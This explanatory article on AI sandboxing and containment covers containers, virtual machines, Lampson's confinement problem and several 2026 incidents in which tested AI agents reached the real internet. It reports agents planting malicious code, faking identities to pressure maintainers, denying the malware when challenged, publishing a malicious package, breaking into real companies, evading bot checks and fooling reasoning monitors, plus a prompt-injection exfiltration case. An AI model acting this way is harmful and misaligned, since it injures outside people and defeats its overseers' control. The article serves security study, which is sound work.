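# Why an AI system escaping its sandbox is treated as an unacceptable security risk

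## Sandboxes, AI agents and the problem of confining a program

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Engineers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust, such as an email attachment that might carry a virus or code a stranger has uploaded to a shared server. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now run their most capable models in sandboxes too, because these models write and run their own code and nobody can predict everything it will do. In 2026 several of the models escaped and broke into real systems. Developers and security specialists treat such an escape as an unacceptable risk. Their reasons depend a good deal on how a sandbox works and how much it can block before it stops being useful.

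### What an agent is, and why developers confine it

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, which accepts typed instructions to a computer. Ordinary software connects the model to these tools in a loop. The model produces a request, for example to run a program, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then produces its next request. The loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

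The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it keeps the model and the software that runs the test outside the sandbox and sends only the agent's commands into it. The sandbox limits what those commands can reach. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on other machines.

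One use of a sandbox is to confine an agent during training. In reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to complete tasks, an agent makes a very large number of attempts, a program scores each one, and the training process adjusts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. People cannot watch all these attempts. Some will include commands that delete files or probe a network, either by mistake or because those commands happened to raise the score. A sandbox keeps the damage on a machine that the developer can wipe.

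Developers also confine agents when they measure how dangerous a model could be. A typical test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For such tests, developers often switch off the filters, instructions and monitors that block harmful use in the released version, because if the model refuses to attack, they can't tell whether it could have succeeded. A capable model is then carrying out attacks with few safeguards, so developers must rely mostly on the sandbox to contain it. Other tests measure whether an agent can escape the sandbox itself. UK AISI said it increasingly runs these, though it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern.

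An alternative to a sandbox is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. The company then added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside one folder, with network access off by default, and requests fell by 84%. So confinement sometimes makes an agent more useful, at least when the task can be done within the sandbox.

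### Containers, virtual machines and network rules

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. To open a file or contact another computer, an ordinary program must send the kernel a request called a system call. Types of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel the confined program can send these requests to.

A container gives a program its own view of the operating system, limited to the program's own files and processes. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), written for the US standards agency, describes this arrangement. The container's image, a package of files, should hold only what the application requires, and the kernel of the host machine supplies everything else. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but they share the kernel with every other program on the host,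 so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them.

Administrators can reduce the danger by filtering the system calls that a container may make. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, explain in their introduction for security researchers that a filter works well when someone tailors it to one known program. A general filter that suits most programs has to allow most of the kernel's functions, which leaves the confined program "only one system call away from host compromise". Google Cloud made a similar point when it introduced gVisor, under the heading "Traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes". Google was promoting an alternative, so its claim calls for some caution, but the NIST bulletin also tells administrators to guard against "escape" from a container. Filters are hard to write for an AI agent because testers often cannot predict which tools it will need.

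A virtual machine has its own kernel, separated from the host's kernel by a program called a hypervisor, which divides the physical computer. An intruder who takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still find another flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. The gVisor developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation but complain that the host must set resources aside for each one and start a full operating system every time. Their own product is a compromise that places a program imitating the Linux kernel between the confined code and the real kernel. The two share no code, so an attacker would need to exploit flaws in both.

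Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Cowork, an office assistant that works on a customer's own computer, runs its code in a full virtual machine.

None of this controls what the program may do over a network. A virtual machine with an ordinary internet connection protects its host but not the systems it can reach online. Engineers have to set network rules separately. They can cut the connection altogether, or route all traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that checks each request against a list of permitted destinations. UK AISI therefore rates a test's isolation on separate scales for the tools the agent can use, host protection and network control. The layers also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent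 with open network access can send out any secret files it can read, and that an agent with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and gain network access that way.

Together these layers are meant to enforce a boundary, the operators' intended limit on what a confined system can reach or affect. Security engineers use several standard terms to describe how an intruder gets through a boundary and what happens next. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a computer system. Privilege is the set of actions that a system permits a user or program to take, from reading a single file to fully controlling the machine. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others connected with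 it.

Credentials need particular care because an attacker can use a stolen password without exploiting any flaw in the software. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request appeared to come from the user, so the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

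### Why the box is rarely sealed

Cutting every connection is easy, but most of the work people want from an agent needs something from outside the sandbox. Modern software is built largely from packages, ready-made components that other programmers publish in online registries, so an agent that cannot fetch them cannot run many of the programs it is supposed to repair. It may also need documentation from the web or a customer's files. AISI built its own toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system, which ruled out many of the tests AISI wanted to run.

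Developers deal with this by opening the sandbox only at certain times and to certain kinds of traffic. When OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs on the company's servers, setup scripts first install software with full internet access. OpenAI then removes any secret keys, and the agent starts work, offline by default. Customers can turn internet access back on, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* provides a ready-made list of about 70 permitted domains that programmers commonly need, including github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. Customers can restrict access further by allowing only requests that fetch information and blocking those that submit or change it.

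A list of permitted sites can still let data escape through the sites it permits. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needed to work. Outsiders showed the company that a malicious file in a customer's folder could use hidden instructions to make Claude upload the customer's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of addresses that were safe to contact, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function the site offers. The custom-built proxy failed, while the virtual machine and the other long-tested components held up.

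This kind of opening counts as outbound access, meaning any path, direct or through another service, by which a confined system can send data or requests outside. Indirect paths are easier to overlook. For example, a sandbox with no internet connection may still be able to contact an internal server that has one.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were worrying about indirect paths half a century ago, when Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, named the confinement problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. Existing protections could keep the service away from the customer's other data, but it could still do harm by working badly or by passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad work produces wrong answers that the customer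 can notice, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can transmit nothing to anyone except its caller.

In Lampson's simplest examples, the service saves the customer's data in a file that its owner can read, or sends the owner a message. Other methods are less direct. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the service can encode information in the amount charged. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while another program on the same computer detects the changes in the machine's speed. That signal is faint and noisy, but as long as the effect is not zero, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

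Lampson sorted these paths into storage channels, such as files; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. As a workable alternative, he proposed a rule he named transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either confined as well or trusted by the customer not to leak. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed that the customer, not the service, should determine what goes into them. The operating system would enforce the customer's choice, for instance by slowing the program to a fixed pace.

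Lampson thought all this could be done. The number of channels was in his view "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and a careful designer could list them and block each one. But he conceded that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he based his argument on the examples he could think of. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 and, according to a Purdue University lecture, concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested capping how much information a covert channel can carry, as a less demanding option for a customer who can tolerate some leakage.

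Unlike Lampson's service, which had an owner waiting outside to pick up the signal, an AI agent in a test may have no accomplice. Lampson was concerned only with leaked data, while the agent's operators worry at least as much about what it does to other computers. Covert channels are therefore a smaller part of the problem than they were for him. His principle of transitivity still applies almost unchanged. A proxy, a package registry and a company's own servers are all programs that the confined agent can call, and each must be either confined or trustworthy. For a customer, Anthropic's upload service was neither, because the customer's files could go to any account.

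### The same question about advanced AI

Around 2010 a small group of researchers began to ask whether people could confine a machine more intelligent than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed a "leakproof" approach to the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence, in which people would create such systems only inside a simulated world. He doubted that it could work, and Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his view that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because nobody can learn anything from a system that lets no information out, which leaves little reason to build it.

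In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while letting people benefit from the system.

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine the "Oracle AI", a system restricted to acting on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable challenges even with this restriction. In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel. The operators cannot close it without losing the whole benefit of the system, and a person has to read what comes through it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already run role-played "AI-box" experiments on whether a system could talk its keeper into releasing it.

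James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy brought the question closer to ordinary engineering practice. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) assumes that any prudent team will test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, before using it. If the system is at least as intelligent as a person, the test itself may be unsafe, so the team needs a container in which to run it. The paper grades containment from light to heavy and weighs the protection against the loss of usefulness. The same three researchers then wrote *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which covers the sandboxing software itself. Other researchers have since proved that no general procedure can contain every possible program, though this does not settle whether a particular system can be contained.

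These researchers were reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, and the Oracle poorly predicted what companies would build. Customers wanted agents that could install packages, read web pages and change files. Anthropic said in 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine.

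## What counts as an escape

The more access developers give an agent, the harder it is to say when it has escaped. An agent may break through a barrier, leave through a connection that someone forgot to close, or misuse its legitimate access. These cases need different fixes, because a stronger barrier does not close a forgotten connection. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found that developers and testers describe these events in such different terms that the events are hard to compare.

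### Four definitions

A containment failure is any event in which a confined system's actions take effect outside the boundary its operators intended, whatever the cause. An unsuccessful attempt, such as probing a firewall that holds, reveals something about the agent but is not a containment failure. The intended boundary may differ from the one the operators built. If an engineer means to cut a sandbox off from the internet but forgets, anything the agent then does online is a containment failure, even though nothing blocked its access.

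Accidental leakage is a containment failure in which human error left the boundary open or missing, as with the engineer's forgotten connection. "Accidental" describes only the opening, and an agent can still do serious damage through it, as several Claude models did in tests that an outside partner had misconfigured.

A deliberate escape is a containment failure in which the system identifies a working barrier and acts to get past it. This requires no malice or wish to be free; an agent might do it to download a missing software package. Some containment failures are neither leakage nor deliberate escape, such as when a firewall crashes by itself or an agent's command switches off a filter the agent never noticed.

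An out-of-scope action uses access that the operators granted, but for a purpose they did not approve. An employee with an office key who copies the client list to sell it has misused their access but has not broken in. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on the incidents of that July, likewise distinguishes scope violations from egress violations, in which traffic leaves the network that should have contained it.

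Bouke works with a broader category. Any action aimed at something the operator has not sanctioned is an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent", and if it has an effect, Bouke calls it a scope escape. That covers break-ins, forgotten connections and abused access alike. Investigators can apply the label without deciding what the agent was thinking, but it hides whether a lock failed or nobody fitted one. Bouke recovers part of that information by splitting the probability of an escape at each attempt into two factors:

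probability of escape = probability that the agent oversteps × probability that the overstep takes effect

If an agent oversteps on one attempt in ten, and the environment lets one overstep in ten succeed, the chance of escape is 1% per attempt. Better training mostly lowers the first rate, and better isolation the second. In 20 of the 22 public incidents that Bouke audited, the environment allowed an effect outside the permitted scope. This is weak evidence of how often boundaries hold, because an attempt that a firewall blocks seldom becomes a public incident.

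An escape can lead to data leakage, theft of model weights or self-replication, but it is distinct from all three. Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential information to someone who should not have it. Lampson's service could leak a customer's data through the bill without affecting any other computer. An escaped agent, meanwhile, may disclose nothing. Theft of weights is the copying of the model itself, which outside hackers could do without an agent's help. An agent that escapes its sandbox does not usually take its weights with it. To self-replicate, it would need to obtain them and suitable hardware, then set up a working copy of itself elsewhere.

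### Was the barrier open, and did the system know?

Investigators can sort containment failures by whether the barrier was open or the system forced it, and by whether the system knew it was outside its permitted area. "Knew" here means only that the system had registered this fact and could act on it, and doesn't imply consciousness. Engineers can often tell from configuration files and logs whether the barrier was open, but it is harder to establish what the system knew.

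| | The system did not know it was outside its permitted area | The system knew it was outside its permitted area |
|---|---|---|
| **The barrier was open** | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company over a connection left on by mistake, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. | Hypothetical: an agent finds a connection that should be off, notes that it may not use it, and uses it anyway. |
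| **The system forced the barrier** | Hypothetical: an agent breaks into the machine that hosts its sandbox, believing that this machine is the practice target. | OpenAI's agents left a sandbox without direct internet access through an unknown software flaw in July 2026. |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. According to Anthropic, the model wrongly assumed that the company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

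The position of OpenAI's agents in the table is partly an inference. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that they got out through a zero-day vulnerability in the proxy that supplied software packages, and an agent is unlikely to exploit a flaw in a barrier without noticing the barrier. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents with an impossible task had been looking for a way to cheat.

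The table's example of an agent using an open connection is hypothetical, but one real case may belong there. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package over a connection that should have been off, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers the model's actions consistent with knowing that it was not in one, but that does not show that it knew.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

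An incident at AISI is a useful test of these definitions because the operators had deliberately granted internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are networks built to imitate a real organisation's systems. Seven models made 122 evaluation runs, and in each run one agent attempted a capture-the-flag challenge. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

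In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in a single run. Mythos 5 made the most runs, but that explains little of the difference. It went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. AISI reported no such actions in the other five models' 44 runs. It cautions against counting the 19 actions as separate incidents, because most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

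That agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code, for words connected with the exercise. It chose an open-source project that had nothing to do with AISI. The agent proposed a change that looked like an ordinary repair but contained hidden malicious code, then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It used one account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

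Another user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent then quietly put in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent timed another false endorsement to look like independent feedback. A maintainer refused the code.

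GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the exercise's own target but used outside companies to do it. It opened accounts with six internet services, got past four tests meant to keep out bots, and placed an attack server on the public internet, but the attack failed. In separate runs of Mythos 5, one agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents working on the same challenge could use them, and left written instructions for cooperating. Later agents found and used what it had left.

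AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and later reviewed every one, more than 212,000 messages in total. It found no resulting real-world harm. But the activity had begun three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran.

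### Why the agents did it

AISI says the attacks happened partly because the agents kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task. The open internet gave them more places to look, and with the filters off, little prevented them from attacking a target once they had found one. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is supposed to teach them to act as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

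In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Bouke's model shows why that is dangerous. If an agent cannot finish within the rules, a run with no limit on attempts ends only when the agent gives up, somebody stops it, or it escapes. If the chance of escape is a constant 1% per attempt and nothing else ends the run, the total chance reaches 63% after 100 attempts. If there is also a 1% chance that the agent gives up at each attempt, the total can never exceed one half. Real agents will not keep to constant rates, so these figures only illustrate how much willingness to stop matters. Faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

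It is less clear whether the agent knew that it was attacking real people. At one point in its reasoning, Mythos 5 leaned towards thinking that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 added, the agent continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

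The agent's arguments for the opposite view were poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues think the agent favoured whatever conclusion let it continue the task. The replays can't show exactly what the agent registered during the original run, so the incident can't be placed confidently in either column of the table.

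### Why it was not a sandbox escape, and why it still counts

AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox, which is correct under the definitions used here. The virtual machines held, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. The agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had set up as intended, which rules out accidental leakage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's incidents on this point with Anthropic's own, which began with a misconfiguration. The agents did get past some working barriers, such as GitHub's checks on new accounts, but those protected GitHub and were not part of the sandbox. AISI granted internet access for downloading tools, so the agents' use of it to deceive strangers counts as out-of-scope action.

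The cooperation between agents is harder to classify. Testers normally want each run to be independent, but the agents that shared accounts through GitHub connected runs that were meant to be separate. If AISI intended to enforce that separation, the exchange crossed a boundary and was a containment failure, even though the agents did not have to break anything.

A security team has good reason to count the whole event as an escape, because it made no difference to the maintainer whether the agent had broken out of a sandbox or used a connection that its operators had provided. AISI also concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off too.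 His criticism of the design is fair, although 112 of the 122 runs involved no such attack.

AISI declared a security incident and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added monitoring during runs, and it was ready to resume most testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The new network controls set limits that the July exercise lacked. An agent that got past them to attack a stranger's project would now breach containment as well as act out of scope.

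### An agent that testers ask to escape

In some tests, the agent's task is to escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, in which testers deliberately build known kinds of weakness into a container and see whether an agent can find and exploit them. Capable models can. An agent that escapes this container has done nothing wrong, and containment has not failed, because the testers' real boundary lies further out. Containment fails if the agent also gets through that outer boundary, even though it was told to escape the container.

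The classification changes when there is no decoy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests having evaluators tell capable models to try to escape the sandboxes that developers actually use. An agent that succeeded would have escaped deliberately and with permission. The barrier would need repair, but the agent would have obeyed its instructions. Permission to escape doesn't cover everything an agent might do next. According to Claw Times, Claude Mythos Preview escaped when a tester asked it to try, then took further steps that nobody had requested.

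### An agent that persuades a person

An agent can also get a person to do what it cannot do itself, a possibility Yudkowsky explored in his "AI-box" experiments. Whether this counts as an escape depends on what the person controls. Suppose an agent invents a technical emergency, and an engineer responds by adding a forbidden address to the sandbox's list of permitted destinations. This is a deliberate escape even though a human changed the setting, because the engineer's approval was one of the barriers, and the agent identified it and got past it by lying.

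The people Mythos 5 tried to persuade had no control over AISI's sandbox. One suspicious GitHub user ran the agent's code inside an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* says that the agent briefly gained full control within that container and looked for login details but recovered nothing, and that AISI found no evidence that it got any further. The agent was running commands on a stranger's computer while its own sandbox remained intact, so this too was an out-of-scope action.

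An agent has not escaped if it accurately explains why it needs access to a website and an engineer with the authority to decide agrees, because the operators have changed the boundary themselves. Investigators may find it hard to tell an honest request from manipulation when the agent gave a false explanation that it believed.

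## Accidental leakage: when the boundary was open by mistake

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic had told the models the connection was off, but it was on, so they did not have to deceive an engineer or defeat a barrier to use it. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents, all in test environments from one contractor, an Israeli company called Irregular.

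### Who should have closed the connection

Irregular has about 45 employees and tests models for several of the largest AI developers before release. Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack inside an environment that is often cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks are impossible, and Irregular then scores the techniques the model tries. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an assignment usually involves running thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours.

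The prompts in the four incidents stated that the model had no internet access, but the environment provided it. Neither company noticed the mismatch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and also calls it a misconfiguration, which is a slightly different explanation. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, an unnamed source said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each had its own idea of how the tests would run.

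Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later described a simpler mistake. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), he told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests, and he cited time pressure. Both accounts could be true. If only some of Irregular's tests needed the internet, each company may have assumed that the other had turned it off for the rest. The events count as accidental leakage on either account, since Irregular says it provided the access unintentionally.

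Only one setting therefore kept the models off the internet. Anthropic later conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Its prompts did not limit where a model could look for the hidden text. Anthropic also acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the runs.

### The real company with a fictional company's name

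One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a real website with the same name. The model's instructions listed the simulated target's internal addresses. Irregular says models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

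In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, discovered that it could reach the real company instead, and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm in the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its longer assessment in September made the harm look worse, reporting that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 continued the attack after recognising that the company was real.

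Across the July incidents, the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the website lacked several common protections and most leading models could easily have broken into it. That is fair as far as hacking ability goes, but it also means that an agent doesn't need to be especially good at hacking to do real damage through an open connection.

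### The package that 15 real systems installed

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, using credentials it had found during the exercise. It had also read a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic finds it plausible, but is not sure, that the exercise's designers intended this solution, which would have harmed nobody on a sealed network.

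The model spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. PyPI required an email address, and the email services the model tried required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then tried and failed to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human player would probably have realised by this stage that the registry was real. The model had noted early on that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay", but decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took that conclusion at face value and now considers it biased.

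Mythos 5 eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted and published the package about 1,400 actions into the run. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

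The harm could easily have been wider, because nothing in the test's design limited it. The damage was probably contained because few people besides security vendors have any reason to install a package less than an hour old.

### Two tests that the models could not end

In the third incident, an unreleased Anthropic research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was attacking machines that it could reach through a gateway. The incident began when its main practice target, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down partway through the exercise, which continued anyway.

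While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet by routing its traffic through the practice targets, which had internet access. Lampson meant his rule of transitivity to prevent this kind of indirect path. The model tested whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.

The model then scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed that machines near its old target were there for other players in the exercise, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It broke into one, downloaded files and installed a script that allowed remote control. More than 400 actions after the break-ins began, the model recognised the name of a real company, decided the company was out of scope and stopped, though replays suggest that it stopped partly by luck.

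Anthropic also replayed the run with one extra instruction allowing the model to end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. Starting from the moment it found its target gone, the model quit within four turns every time. This suggests that permission to quit might have prevented the third incident even with the connection open.

The fourth incident was the earliest. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the other three.

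### Seven runs among how many?

Anthropic began looking for such incidents because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic started the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have gone online. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company.

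This search missed the January incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts did not find all of them. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking and from reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

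The rate of seven runs in 481 million is a poor guide to how an agent behaves when someone asks it to hack a target and leaves internet access on. The first review gives a better idea, although it also counted runs in which Claude could have got online, rather than only those with a connection known to be open. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The rate also depends heavily on the test, and Mythos 5 went out of scope far more often in AISI's July exercise.

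An AI reviewer might not catch everything. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation persuaded them too. The wider search did find that incident, so it was not misled in the same way in that case.

### Months without an alarm

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching old transcripts. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, from April, for about three months. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations in the July disclosure, and the two it reached had not detected anything. PyPI's systems removed the package at the time, but this did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection.

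There was plenty of time to step in. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between reaching the internet and publishing its package. An alarm at the first contact with an outside address could have stopped it well before any real system ran the code. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admits that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

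Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary security tools raise alarms about behaviour the testers asked for. It adds that the incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed. "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

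Irregular has a point about the attacks, but a monitor did not have to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, because any traffic to an outside address means something is wrong in a test with no internet access. That check works only if the people running the test agree on whether it should have internet access, and according to Axios's source, these companies did not agree.

### One contractor, four developers

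On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. As in Anthropic's tests, the model had been told it had no internet access.

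Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that its model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. According to EconoTimes, Meta later said that the model had accessed information and changed a website's database during a test in early July. Google was the last to go public. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had confirmed that a Gemini model reached systems at three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Irregular had told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), but the public learned of the cases one at a time.

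A contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once. Irregular says different models targeted the real website and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. So one badly chosen name and one open connection exposed the same website to models from competing companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a supply-chain problem rather than independent model failures.

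Irregular goes further, saying that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three July incidents each involved a different scenario. A name collision cannot explain why one model published a package on PyPI and another scanned thousands of addresses after its target shut down. The open connection may be a common cause, but as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a shared root cause does not make the cases a single incident.

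Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the name collision: human oversight, the real website being little known, and the possibility that somebody registers a matching name after a test has been designed. Irregular proposes to keep rechecking its fictional names, which would directly address only the last of these. Irregular has not given a total number of incidents, and outsiders cannot work out the number of victims by adding up the disclosures, because several developers' models attacked the same website.

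Irregular is more convincing when it denies, in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), that any of this was a "sandbox escape", because the models left by an open path.

### Why an agent finds the open door

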